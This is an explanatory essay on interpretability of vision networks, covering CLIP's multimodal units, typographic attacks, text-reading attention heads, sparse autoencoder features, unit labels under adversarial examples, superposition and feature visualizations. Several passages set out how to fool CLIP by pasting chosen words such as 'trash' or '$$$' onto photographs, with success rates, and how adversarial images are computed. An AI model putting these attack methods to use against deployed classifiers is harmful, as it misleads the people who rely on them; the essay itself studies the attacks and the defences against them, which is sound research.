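The team also sampled 50 CLIP units from the same layer and judged 76% of them interpretable (95% confidence interval: 64% to 88%). Another 18% responded to several unrelated things, each recognizable on its own, and the team could not make sense of the remaining 6%.

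Goh and colleagues liken these units to brain cells that neuroscientists reported in 2005, including one that responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, drawings of her and her written name. In the course notes *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024), Feucht finds the analogy odd. CLIP has to map images to high-level meanings to match captions, so some abstraction of this kind is expected, although it is surprising to find it in single units. She adds that the brain findings are themselves contested, and that one of the scientists behind them now doubts that line of work. The evidence about unit 244 doesn't depend on the analogy.

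### Words that change the answer

Unit 1330 of the same model responds to both piggy banks and the string "$$$". OpenAI calls it the finance neuron and reports that adding this string to an image can make the model classify a dog as a piggy bank. This is a typographic attack, which adds misleading words to an image. It requires no access to the network, and a handwritten label on a household object is often enough.

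To measure the effect, Goh and colleagues pasted a short text at eight fixed positions on each of 1,000 ImageNet validation photographs, using the same style of lettering throughout. An attack succeeded if the intended class became the model's top prediction. Photographs the model had already put in that class did not count. Without the text, the model classified 74.2% of the images correctly. The table gives results for linear probes.

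| Intended class | Pasted text | Pixels changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waste container | trash | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| Great white shark | shark | 8.33% | 62.2% |
| Siamese cat | meow | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| Piggy bank | $$$ | 6.99% | 36.4% |

The best attacks reached 97%. In one example, the model gave a photograph of a chihuahua a 17.5% probability of being a chihuahua. With "pizza" written across the photograph, that probability fell to 1.5%, and the model gave pizza a probability of 83.7%.

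These rates apply to words chosen for their effect. The team found some by looking for units sensitive to text, and others by trying short ImageNet class names. A random word on a random photograph would presumably mislead the model less often. The eight copies also make the text far more prominent than a shop sign or watermark usually is.

### A broken detector or a label that is too narrow

If someone had examined unit 1330 using only photographs without writing and labelled it "piggy bank", its response to a dog with "$$$" written across it would look like a false alarm. The same response is correct under the label "finance", because the unit detects a wider concept that includes dollar signs.

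The classification is still wrong, because something between the unit and the answer treats evidence of money as evidence of a piggy bank. That rule is reasonable for ImageNet photographs, where few other classes involve money. The error is therefore in how the network, or the probe on top of it, uses the unit, and a correct description of the unit helps to expose it. "Trash", "meow" and "$$$" are not the names of the classes they trigger. Goh and colleagues found them by studying which texts the units respond to, and the attacks then worked on photographs of many different things. The units' labels thus passed a serious test by predicting behaviour on images nobody had tried yet. The success rates don't show how much of the effect passes through unit 1330, since pasted text changes the activations of many units at once.

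But it can be too easy to explain a unit's odd mix of triggers by saying that it represents a wider concept. Goh and colleagues also found a unit for Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, and another for actors and velociraptors. The items in each group seem to be linked by spelling, and the researchers don't rule out coincidence. Calling the list of triggers a concept doesn't help us predict which other images will activate the unit. "Finance" is a more useful description of the piggy-bank unit because it suggests further triggers, and the words "price" and "cheap" do activate that unit.

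A visualization restricted to one facet would hide this range of responses. If the chosen facet is indoor scenes, the picture may show a piggy bank or coins without indicating that the unit also responds to writing. Examples from a dataset without text would miss this too. Someone has to suspect that the unit responds to text before asking for the text facet, and people who don't suspect it are the most likely to be misled by a typographic attack.

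Looking only at a unit's strongest responses can also mislead. One unit for an African region responded most strongly to flags and country names, which on their own would suggest that it detects national symbols. When the team labelled more than 400 images across the unit's whole range of responses, they found that the medium responses, which are much more common, were mostly related to the ethnicity of the people shown.

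### Whether drawings are unusual for CLIP

CLIP was trained on images from the web, which has many comics, clip art and scanned paintings, so drawings may not be out-of-distribution for it. OpenAI has not published the training images of RN50x4, but Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, examined LAION, an open collection of web images that others have used to train their own versions of CLIP. They labelled 19,000 of its images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, mainly by whether fine texture was intact, and trained classifiers to sort the rest. In a de-duplicated set of 200 million images, at least 7.9% were renditions, or 13.9% under a less strict threshold. The shares for ImageNet were 0.4% and 1.2%.

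They then trained CLIP models from scratch on 57 million images each, varying the proportion of renditions, and tested them on cleaned collections of photographs and of renditions.

| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million photographs, 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of the web collection | 37.0% | 39.6% |

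Removing renditions from the training data cut accuracy on renditions by more than half but left accuracy on photographs intact. The relative loss was about the same for training sets of 4 to 57 million images, so training on more photographs is unlikely to close the gap.

This corrected an earlier conclusion from *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023), which had reported that CLIP still did well on sketches when trained without images that closely resembled the test images. Mayilvahanan and colleagues ran their classifiers on that pruned training set and found that at least 6.4% of it still consisted of renditions. A network trained without sketches of dogs can still learn how sketches work from sketches of other things. But the photograph-only model still recognized some renditions, and *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional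 Generalization?* (2025) likewise concludes that CLIP generalizes weakly to kinds of image it has never seen, and does worse than models trained on them.

The Spider-Man unit shows that a single label can be true of photographs, drawings and words together, which the texture-dependent networks of the previous section gave little reason to expect. But CLIP's training images almost certainly included Spider-Man in all three forms, so the unit is poor evidence that a label holds in a medium that training left out. It therefore doesn't justify checking other units only on photographs.

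Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured accuracy and did not examine units, but they have released their models, so others could. One could label the units of the photograph-only model using photographs, show them sketches, and repeat this with the model trained on both. If units like number 244 appear only in the second model, their breadth comes from having seen the drawings. If some appear in the first, captions alone can produce part of that breadth.

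The web images used to train CLIP also contain words, such as watermarks, slogans and price tags. These words usually agree with the rest of the picture, so a typographic attack is unusual in pairing an object with a word that contradicts it.

### Which parts of CLIP carry the words

Goh and colleagues studied single convolutional units, but recent work mostly uses CLIP models whose image network is a vision transformer. This kind of network cuts the image into patches and represents each as a vector called a token. An additional token, the class token, collects the information the network needs for its output. Small modules called attention heads each assign weights to the patches and add a weighted mix of their contents to the class token. A head that puts most of its weight on patches with writing is therefore a plausible source of the model's response to written words.

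Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, looked for such heads in OpenCLIP models, open versions of CLIP. They pasted a word at the bottom of 10,000 photographs that originally had little text and calculated the share of each head's attention to the patches that fell on the word. In the smallest model, a few heads scored more than two standard deviations above the average, all of them in the second half of the network. Results from linear probes also fit this pattern. The pasted word was hard to identify from the class token in early layers and easy to identify after the layers with those heads, whereas information about the object built up gradually.

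Attention to a word doesn't prove that a head passes on information about it, so Hufe and colleagues tested the effect of switching heads off. Starting with the most word-focused head, they set each head's contribution to the class token to zero and kept the change if it improved accuracy on attacked images. They stopped before the accuracy loss on ordinary images reached one percentage point, having switched off at most about 10% of the heads. On ImageNet-100, a subset of 100 classes, accuracy under attack rose by 17 to 22 points depending on the model. In a finer experiment, they left the heads on and shifted their attention from the patches to the class token itself, which weakened the attack more as the shift increased.

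This is good evidence about what the heads do, and it includes a modest test under distribution shift. Hufe and colleagues chose the heads using computer-pasted words, but switching them off also helped on three collections of real photographs containing misleading notes, by 9 to 31 points. One head's responses to ordinary photographs fell into two distinct groups, and inspection showed that the stronger responses came from images with incidental text such as watermarks. The description "responds to writing" therefore held for kinds of writing that were not used to select the heads.

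The repair removes the information only from the class token. Systems that connect CLIP to a language model often also use the patch tokens, which still contain the words. The location of the information may also vary with the method. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) reports that interventions in early layers of a vision transformer already reduce typographic attacks. Its full method cut the attacks' success rate from 39.1% to 2.8% when the pasted text was large, and from 39.4% to 1.6% when it was small. Both findings could be right if early layers handle the shapes of letters before a later head passes the word to the class token.

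### Features from sparse autoencoders

A single unit often responds to several unrelated things, so many researchers now look for concepts in combinations of units. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that learns such combinations. It rewrites a layer's activation vector $x$ as

$$x = \sum_i a_i v_i + b + \varepsilon$$

where the $v_i$ are fixed directions called features, $a_i$ is how active feature $i$ is on this image, $b$ is a constant and $\varepsilon$ is the part the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Training makes $\varepsilon$ small while allowing only a few features to be active at once. People then label a feature as they would label a unit, from the images that activate it most.

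In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders with 30,000 features on the class token of several CLIP models, allowing 64 to be active per image. They estimated how much each feature contributed to a given answer and flagged those that contributed far more than usual for that class. They found over 220 failures, some caused by writing in the image and others by ambiguous words ("crane" as a bird or a machine), compound nouns such as "Egyptian cat", or accidental correlations in the data. Rephrasing the class name as "an image of ..." reduced the effect of writing in the image, so the typographic problem comes partly from the wording of the text prompt and not only from the image network.

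Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, gave each attention head its own set of sparse features. In some heads, most features responded to images of similar objects. In others, the images that activated a feature shared only similar writing. They measured this difference with two scores, one for how alike a feature's top images are and one for how much of the feature's activation comes from patches with text. In the late layers, the two scores largely agreed on which heads respond to text.

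Redirecting the reading heads' attention away from the patches raised average accuracy over five models from 55.1% to 70.8% on one collection of attacked photographs, and from 45.6% to 75.8% on another. In the same comparison, the method of Hufe and colleagues reached 66.1% and 63.7%. Accuracy on clean images fell by an average of 0.4 points when heads were selected by the text score and 1.0 when they were selected by the similarity score. The abstract's figure of a loss of up to 1% is somewhat optimistic, since one of the largest models lost 2.9 points. Suppressing a head only when its output was unusually strong reduced that loss to 0.4. Liu and colleagues leave many heads between the two clear groups unassigned, which seems right, because a head can carry some of both kinds of information.

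None of this shows that a sparse feature keeps its meaning on unusual images. Dreyer and colleagues come closest, with a skin cancer classifier built on a CLIP model. Two influential features appeared to encode a red or pink tint and counted as evidence against melanoma. When the researchers made the images redder, accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5% to 59.9%, and accuracy on other lesions rose from 68.1% to 82.8%. Both changes were in the direction expected from the features' labels. The test confirms that the classifier relied on redness, but the researchers measured only the classifier's answers, not whether the two features still tracked redness in the altered images.

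Sparse features can also fail in ways that units don't. The autoencoder learns its directions from a particular set of images, and both of these teams used ImageNet photographs for their general CLIP models. On a charcoal drawing, more of the activation vector may end up in $\varepsilon$, where no feature describes it. Also, only 64 features can be active at once, so a feature that ranks 65th is set to zero. Pasting a word on a photograph of a dog could therefore switch off a "dog" feature by activating other features more strongly, even though the evidence for the dog is unchanged. Results on drawings should therefore include the size of $\varepsilon$ and the feature's value before the cut-off, along with its final activation.

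*Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) treats features as hypotheses to test by controlled intervention. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) found that only 10 to 15% of features in CLIP's deeper layers were steerable, meaning that adjusting them changes the output in a usable way. For the rest, a label may describe what activates the feature but not how the network uses it.

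The evidence on adversarial perturbations is even more indirect. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) compares sparse autoencoders trained on ordinary and adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks. At the same sparsity, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks more accurately. This fits the idea that ordinary networks pack more features into the same number of units, which might let a small change in the image disturb many features at once. But a feature could be easy to reconstruct and still respond to the wrong thing in a perturbed image.

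*EXPOSE* (2026) examines the question on tissue slides, where a network may rely on traits of one data source, such as a laboratory's staining, that are useless elsewhere. It masks source-specific sparse features while training a classifier to predict relapse, then evaluates the classifier on other sources. This can show whether a shortcut depends on features that can be found and removed. A pathologist would have to examine what activates a feature labelled "tumour cell" on another laboratory's slides to learn whether it still responds to tumour cells there.

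## Object detectors shown adversarial images

A "bird head" unit may stay inactive on a sketch because the sketch lacks a feature the unit responds to, such as feathers or colour. An adversarial photograph of a bird still shows everything a person can see in the original, so if the unit does detect bird heads, it should respond to both photographs in the same way, whatever class the network outputs for the altered one.

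### Half a million altered photographs

Dong, Su and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples*, ran this test on AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-18. They took the 50,000 photographs of the ImageNet validation set and picked ten target classes for each, namely those with the lowest average probability. They then computed one adversarial image per target, 500,000 in all. For a photograph $x$ and a target class $y^*$, the adversarial image $x^*$ minimizes

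$$\lambda\, d(x, x^*) + \sum_{i=1}^{3} \ell\big(y^*, f_i(x^*)\big)$$

Here $d$ is the distance between the two images, and $\ell$ is small when network $f_i$ gives the target class a high probability. The first term keeps the change small. The sum pushes all three networks towards the same mistake, because images that fool several networks tend to fool others. AlexNet and VGG-16 each classified only 0.32% of the altered images correctly, and ResNet-18 0.02%.

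The unlikely targets make the test severe. A network's cat units may be working correctly even when it labels a tabby as a tiger cat, but if it labels a bulbul (a songbird) as a moving van, an error must show up somewhere between the pixels and the output. Either the units still respond to the bird and later layers produce the wrong label, as with CLIP's finance unit, or the units themselves no longer track what is in the picture.

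For each unit, Dong and colleagues collected the 1% of images that activated it most, which gave 500 real photographs and 5,000 adversarial ones. Unit 147 in the last pooling layer of VGG-16 responded to bird heads in the real photographs. Its top adversarial images showed many kinds of objects, and the network misclassified most of the displayed examples as birds. Altered photographs of real birds activated the unit less. Dong and colleagues concluded that such units "do not truly detect semantic objects/parts" and respond only to recurring patches that help tell classes apart.

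### Contents against target classes

A few displayed images prove little, so Dong and colleagues also compared the classes in each unit's lists. Let $p$ be the share of each class among the unit's top real photographs. For the top adversarial images there are two such lists. One, $q$, goes by the original class, which is what the picture still shows. The other, $\tilde q$, goes by the target class. The two similarities are

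$$\mathrm{CS}_1=\frac{p^\top C q}{\sqrt{p^\top C p}\,\sqrt{q^\top C q}}, \qquad \mathrm{CS}_2=\frac{p^\top C \tilde q}{\sqrt{p^\top C p}\,\sqrt{\tilde q^\top C \tilde q}}$$

The matrix $C$ gives partial credit for related classes, based on how many steps apart their names are in WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. A class has similarity 1 with itself, about 0.14 with a class two steps away and almost 0 with a class four steps away.

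Suppose there are only two classes, birds and vans, with no similarity between them, so that $C$ is the identity matrix. A unit's top real photographs are 90% birds, so $p = (0.9, 0.1)$. Its top adversarial images show birds in 20% of cases, so $q = (0.2, 0.8)$, but in 80% of cases the attack's target was "bird", so $\tilde q = (0.8, 0.2)$. Then

$$\mathrm{CS}_1=\frac{0.9\times0.2+0.1\times0.8}{0.906\times0.825}\approx 0.35, \qquad \mathrm{CS}_2=\frac{0.9\times0.8+0.1\times0.2}{0.906\times0.825}\approx 0.99$$

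On altered images, this unit is a poor guide to what the picture shows and an excellent guide to the class the attacker chose.

Dong and colleagues plotted both similarities against $p^\top C p$, which is high for units that respond to a narrow group of related classes. Five volunteers compared 2,000 pairs of units, and their choice of which unit represented the higher-level concept matched this score 84% to 89% of the time. As the score rose, CS1 fell and CS2 rose in all three networks. Units for objects and parts thus seemed to respond as if the picture showed the target class, while units for colours and textures kept responding to what it actually showed.

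The fall in CS1 is weaker evidence than it looks. The two similarities can both be high, although Dong and colleagues write that they can't. If a unit responds to birds and vans equally, all three lists may be (0.5, 0.5), which makes both similarities 1. A colour unit responds to many classes, so it gets a high CS1 almost automatically, whether or not the attack disturbed it. The rise in CS2 is more convincing, because a unit that responds to few classes can match the target list only if the attack activates it for those targets.

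Whole layers shifted too. Dong and colleagues treated all activations in the last convolutional layer as one vector and computed two ratios of average distances:

- $r_1$ is the distance from an altered image to real photographs of its original class, divided by the distance between real photographs of that class.
- $r_2$ is the distance from an altered image to real photographs of the target class, divided by the distance between real photographs of the original class and of the target class.

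Both $r_1$ and $r_2$ would be about 1 if the attack had no effect on the layer. On average, $r_1$ was 1.07 in AlexNet, 1.26 in VGG-16 and 1.34 in ResNet-18, and $r_2$ was 0.80, 0.73 and 0.76. In VGG-16, an altered bird was therefore 26% further from real birds than real birds are from one another, and 27% closer to its target class than a real bird is. AlexNet's altered images had hardly moved away from their original class, though they had moved towards the target.

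The altered bird's activations can move towards those of real vans without matching them. Dong and colleagues fitted a Gaussian distribution to each class's activations on the training photographs, then checked how probable each image's activations were for the class the network predicted. A randomly chosen adversarial image had less probable activations than a randomly chosen real one 82% of the time in AlexNet, 85% in VGG-16 and 93% in ResNet-18. So the attack activates many of the units typical of the false class, but not in the combination that a real member of the class produces. An attacker who knew about this check could presumably compute images that pass it.

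### How many labels survive

Dong, Bao and colleagues (2019) repeated the comparison using Network Dissection in *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples*, a short paper with the same title as the 2017 one. They counted the units that matched a human concept on the photographs in Network Dissection's probing dataset, then counted again on adversarial versions of those photographs. The table gives the matching units as a percentage of all units, apparently in the last convolutional layer only.

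| | Objects, real | Objects, adversarial | Textures, real | Textures, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 17.2 | 10.2 | 13.3 | 12.1 |
| VGG-16 | 34.6 | 6.4 | 11.9 | 2.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 33.8 | 6.1 | 12.7 | 4.3 |

In VGG-16 and ResNet-18, about four in five object detectors disappeared on adversarial images. The count allows a unit to match a different concept after the attack, so the share that kept their original label may be even smaller than one in five. Texture detectors disappeared almost as often, which contradicts the impression from 2017 that attacks leave lower-level concepts intact. But the 2017 curves covered all convolutional layers, and colour and texture detectors in early layers may well hold up better than the few texture units near the output.

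Network Dissection usually calls a unit a detector when its intersection over union with a concept exceeds 0.04, which is a low threshold. A unit can pass with most of its active area outside the concept, and a small disturbance is enough to push it below the threshold. The table therefore counts lost labels but doesn't show how much each unit's overlap with its concept changed.

### Which units an attack changes

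*Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2019) tracks labelled units in ResNet-152 under individual attacks. One attack changed the network's prediction from "table lamp" to "studio couch", and another changed it from "airliner" to "seashore". In the last block of layers, the attacks suppressed the units labelled "lamp" and "airplane" and made those labelled "sofa" and "beach" active over more of the image. They affected colour units in an early layer more selectively. The lamp attack weakened a unit for orange, but the airliner attack did not affect a unit for blue, probably because both the sky and the sea are blue.

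They found the same two effects in the pixels of adversarial images, using other networks. They divided each image into regions of 13 by 13 pixels, removed the perturbation from one region at a time and measured the class scores. In some regions the perturbation had mainly lowered the true class's score, in others it had mainly raised the target class's score, and in the rest it had done both.

The two unit-by-unit cases are only illustrations, but Xu and colleagues also tested whether attacks affect labelled units more than others. They ranked the units in a layer by how much an attack changed the area where each was active, then compared the concept scores of the most affected units with those of random units. In most comparisons, the most affected units matched concepts significantly better, especially in the later layers.

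In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) similarly describe an adversarial attack on a scene classifier as an attack on the units that are important for a class. They judged a unit's importance by removing units and testing how well the network still recognized the class. For example, they tested how well it recognized a ski resort without a few units that detect snow, mountains, trees and houses.

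When the network labels an altered van "bird", its bird units respond, and the later layers use them much as they do for real birds. The error therefore arises in or before the bird units. If they had stayed inactive, the fault would lie in the later layers. We should expect roughly this result for units near the output, because a network that relies on its bird units to answer "bird" can hardly give that answer unless something activates them, and the attack searches for image changes that activate them.

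### Whether these units detect objects

Dong and colleagues are right that unit 147 doesn't detect birds if a bird detector must respond to birds and nothing else on every possible image, including images computed to break the unit. By that standard, a smoke detector doesn't detect smoke either, since steam can set it off. In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah and colleagues set a lower standard, by which a flawed detector still counts if it is useful to think of it as one. They add that a misfire can itself be interesting.

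The lower standard for labels is good enough for someone who wants to know why a network separates Labradors from beagles on ordinary photographs, but not for someone who inspects the units to catch a classifier's mistakes on images from strangers. An attack that fools the classifier also activates the units that seem to confirm its answer. Olah and colleagues suggested that people might one day train networks using feedback from interpretability tools, and they warned that this would also put the tools in an adversarial setting. Training would then search for weaknesses in the labels even if nobody meant any harm.

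A different reply is that the unit may correctly indicate what the network used. If a photograph of a van is altered so that the network answers "bird", the picture still contains no bird head, but the network may well have based its answer on its evidence for one. An explanation of the network should convey that. CS1 checks whether the picture contains a bird head, so it counts a faithful explanation of a fooled network as a failure.

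I think this reply is mostly correct, but it should count whatever activated a unit as "the evidence the network used" only if the unit affected the answer, which one can test by switching the unit off. Otherwise, no unit could ever be wrong. Xu and colleagues ran a similar test by masking units that were sensitive to attack and labelled with concepts of the target class. In preliminary results, this made the network more robust but slightly less accurate on clean images. That supports the claim that the falsely activated units help cause the wrong answer, although it is weak evidence about any single unit.

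Even then, the label is only half an explanation. On an ordinary photograph, "bird head" identifies both the evidence the network used and the part of the picture that supplied it. On the altered van, the evidence came from a pattern that nobody can see, and the label doesn't describe that pattern. The alternative that Dong and colleagues propose has the same weakness, since the van contains no patch that a person would recognize as typical of birds. "Bird head, in images that nobody has optimized against this network" is clumsy, but it fits the results better than either description.

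### Labels that predicted mistakes

Like Goh and colleagues with CLIP, Mu and Andreas used descriptions of units to predict a network's mistakes on new images, though only for a few units of a ResNet-18 trained to recognize scenes. Their *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020) replaced Network Dissection's single labels with logical formulas of up to ten concepts joined by AND, OR and NOT. Network Dissection labels unit 106 "bullring". The longer formula includes tennis courts, baseball fields and other sports grounds but excludes football fields, and it raises the unit's intersection over union from 0.05 to 0.17. The average over all units rose from 0.059 to 0.099, so even the longer descriptions match the units' activations only loosely.

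Mu and Andreas inspected 128 units and judged that 69% responded to a meaningful combination of concepts and 31% to at least some unrelated ones. They then searched the weights that connect units to classes for connections that made no sense. One unit that contributed to "clean room" also responded to ice and igloos. When they pasted an igloo into a photograph of a corridor, the network's prediction changed from "corridor" to "clean room". A unit that contributed to "swimming hole" responded to water that was not blue, so they coloured the water in a swimming hole blue, and the prediction changed to "grotto".

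Making the water blue also changed the output of several other networks trained on the same scenes, so the reliance on murky water probably comes from the training photographs. The igloo didn't cause errors in the other networks, which is consistent with the mistake depending on a peculiar unit in this one network.

Mu and Andreas give only a few successful examples and no success rate. They varied the size and position of the pasted objects and found that the igloo worked quite reliably unless it was too small. A similar edit that changed the model's answer from "street" to "fire escape" was less reliable. Pasting in an igloo also changes the activations of many units at once, and Mu and Andreas warn against treating descriptions of single units as proof of what caused an answer.

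The labels in these experiments describe units in terms of concepts, so they predicted the effect of changes that people can see and name, such as adding an igloo. They failed on changes that an optimizer computed from the network's gradients, because no list of concepts will include the faint pattern that makes a van activate unit 147.

### Training for consistent units

Dong and colleagues also tried to repair the units. They fine-tuned the three networks with the loss

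$$\alpha\,\ell(y, f(x)) + (1-\alpha)\,\ell(y, f(x^*)) + \beta\,\lVert \phi(x)-\phi(x^*)\rVert^2$$

where $x^*$ is an adversarial version of $x$, $y$ is the correct class and $\phi$ is the vector of activations in the last convolutional layer. The first two terms are ordinary adversarial training. The third, which they call the consistent loss, penalizes any difference between the units' responses to the photograph and to its altered version. Without it, a network could learn the right answer for $x^*$ while its units still behaved differently.

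The top adversarial images for the displayed units now showed much the same concepts as the top photographs. CS1 stayed high and CS2 stayed low even for units with narrow concepts. The average $r_1$ fell to between 0.98 and 0.99, and $r_2$ rose to between 0.87 and 0.92. Accuracy on real photographs fell by 2 to 5 percentage points, while accuracy on the 500,000 adversarial images rose from almost zero to between 41% and 46%.

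But those images had been computed against the original networks, so this test is much easier than a fresh attack on the fine-tuned ones. When Dong and colleagues attacked the fine-tuned networks using the fast gradient sign method with a limit of 5 brightness steps, VGG-16 classified only 10% of the images correctly and the other two networks about 4%.

The 2019 paper generated a new set of adversarial images for each network, and its results are less encouraging. Consistency training raised the share of VGG-16 units that matched objects on adversarial images from 6.4% to 17.4%. The share rose from 10.2% to 11.3% in AlexNet and from 6.1% to 6.8% in ResNet-18. In ResNet-18, the share of units that matched textures rose much more, from 4.3% to 15.0%. Consistency training therefore made some labels more durable, but it helped object detectors very little in two of the three networks. These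 networks also lost more accuracy on real photographs, between 6 and 12 points.

The repaired units seem to help people spot an attack. To find the most influential units for each answer in the fine-tuned networks of 2017, Dong and colleagues removed one unit's activation at a time and recorded how much the output changed. For an image of a bulbul that the network still misclassified as a moving van, the most influential units included one for birds. Someone who sees that a bird unit contributed to the answer "moving van" has good reason to be suspicious.

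### Interference between features

One proposed explanation for why an invisible pattern can activate a bird unit starts from superposition, the idea that a layer represents more features than it has units. Each feature is a direction, as in a sparse autoencoder, and a layer with 512 units can have at most 512 directions at right angles to each other. If the layer represents thousands of features, their directions must overlap, and each unit contributes to many features.

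Write the activation vector as $h=\sum_i a_i v_i$, as for the autoencoder but without the constant and the error, and with every direction $v_i$ of length 1. Reading off feature $j$ then gives

$$v_j^\top h = a_j + \sum_{i\neq j} a_i\,(v_j^\top v_i)$$

The sum is interference from the other features. Few features are active on a natural image, so the sum stays small. An attack can slightly activate many features that all push the reading the way the attacker wants. Suppose a "bird head" direction overlaps by 0.1 with each of 400 unrelated features. Raising each feature by 0.025 adds 400 × 0.025 × 0.1 = 1 to the "bird head" reading. A clearly visible bird head might add as much, but here no single feature has changed noticeably.

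In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) tested this account on small networks that they could analyse exactly. Each network had to compress evidence for $k$ classes into $m$ numbers and then identify the class with the most evidence. When $m$ equalled $k$, the classes had separate directions and all 1,000 attacks failed. When $m$ was smaller, attacks succeeded, and they closely matched the perturbation predicted from the overlaps between class directions. The cosine similarity between the actual and predicted perturbations was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 numbers and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30 numbers.

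The account may also explain why one altered photograph could mislead AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-18. In the small networks, the arrangement of features depended on which inputs tended to occur together. When these correlations were strong enough to determine the arrangement, 98% of attacks computed on one network also worked on another, compared with 5% when the inputs were uncorrelated.

For a test on real images, Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on small photographs in ten classes, with a narrow layer inserted before the class scores. An attack that changed the prediction from "truck" to "car" also lowered the "horse" score and raised the "ship" score. The researchers measured how well the overlaps between class directions predicted these side effects on classes other than the original and target. The correlation was 0.89 when the narrow layer had 2 dimensions and 0.16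 when it had 10. Networks with the narrowest layer were only 59% accurate, but the pattern also appeared without an inserted layer. There, a stronger penalty on large weights reduced the effective number of dimensions from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

With 29 effective dimensions for ten classes, overlap predicted very little about the attacks. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, and they say that other weaknesses may dominate in networks with spare capacity. Their main results concern directions for whole classes at the end of a network, and they have only preliminary results for features in intermediate layers. Applying their account to unit 147 is therefore a plausible extrapolation.

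If interference causes the vulnerability, adversarial training should reduce the overlap between features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* reports this reduction in small networks that represent up to 100 features with 20 units. The networks represented fewer features after adversarial training, and in the pair compared in detail, interference between features was about twice as strong in the network trained without it. Some adversarially trained networks were more robust than their remaining overlap would suggest, so the arrangement of features seems to matter as well as their number.

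The same paper offers this as the reason earlier researchers found the units of adversarially trained networks easier to interpret, since a unit that takes part in fewer features has fewer unrelated triggers. The 2019 counts only partly fit this explanation. On real photographs, consistency training raised the share of texture detectors in VGG-16 from 11.9% to 18.0% but lowered the share of object detectors from 34.6% to 30.9%.

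## Feature visualizations are themselves unusual images

An attack that makes a network classify a van as a bird follows the network's gradient, and so does feature visualization. The attack has to stay close to the original photograph, but a visualization usually starts from noise, so it can end up much further from the training images. People still use visualizations to explain how a unit handles ordinary photographs, which assumes that the unit responds to both kinds of image for the same reasons.

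### How far the images are from photographs

*Deep Neural Networks Are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2015) describes images that people can't recognize but that networks assign to a class with high confidence. These "fooling images" come from a search for a high class score, and so do class visualizations. The main difference is the regularizer, which makes a visualization look meaningful to people but doesn't necessarily make it any more normal for the network. *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models* (2025) points out that the basic procedure doesn't ensure that the result corresponds to a real image.

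In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small six-layer network to tell ImageNet photographs from visualizations of Inception v1 (GoogLeNet), including unfinished ones from different stages of optimization. It classified 99.49% of new images correctly. It did equally well on visualizations made without the usual jitter, rotation and rescaling, and reached 99.19% on visualizations from an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Visualizations also tend to activate a unit much more strongly than any photograph does. The gap was smaller in the adversarially trained network, where a few units responded slightly more to some photograph than to their own visualization.

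Feature visualizations differ from photographs partly in their fine detail. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, from coarse to fine, and photographs have little energy in the fine ones. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) averaged the wave patterns across a vision transformer's visualizations of all 1,000 ImageNet classes and found much more energy in the fine patterns than in ImageNet images. They did not see this excess in older networks such as VGG.

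Even the network used to make a visualization can misclassify it. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) made class visualizations for ResNet-50 with the standard method, and ResNet-50 assigned only 21.3% of them to the intended class. This can happen because the method maximizes the raw score of one class without preventing other classes' scores from rising higher.

### The sanity check

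None of this proves that the explanation is wrong, because a separate classifier can tell two kinds of image apart by details that the network under study doesn't use. Geirhos and colleagues therefore examined activations inside Inception v1. They reasoned that if a visualization of "cat" explains how the network recognizes photographed cats, it should activate roughly the same units as cat photographs do in the layers that lead to the answer.

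They used units in the last layer, because each of these stands for a known class. They picked ten classes at random, made ten visualizations for each, and discarded photographs that the network misclassified. For every layer they computed the Spearman rank correlation between the activations that two images produced, and averaged it over three kinds of pairs:

- two photographs of the same class ($\rho_{\text{same}}$)
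- two photographs of different classes ($\rho_{\text{diff}}$)
- a photograph and a visualization of the same class ($\rho_{\text{vis}}$)

They then scaled the result so that 1 is the similarity of two photographs of one class and 0 is the similarity of photographs from different classes:

$$s=\frac{\rho_{\text{vis}}-\rho_{\text{diff}}}{\rho_{\text{same}}-\rho_{\text{diff}}}$$

If, for illustration, the correlations were 0.30 for the same class, 0.20 for different classes and 0.22 for the visualization, $s$ would be 0.2. The researchers compared only a sample of the pairs because comparing them all would have taken about 1,800 years.

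The similarity $s$ stayed near 0 through the first two thirds of the layers, where a visualization of "cat" was about as similar to cat photographs as a photograph of a pizza is. The similarity rose in the last third. Two other similarity measures showed the same pattern.

The search itself partly causes the late rise, because it maximizes a score that the last layers feed into directly. Geirhos and colleagues add that similar activations in late layers can result from different units in earlier ones. They would accept different edges and colours in the first layers, but other researchers describe the middle layers as responding to textures and parts of objects, which a good picture of a cat should share with a real one.

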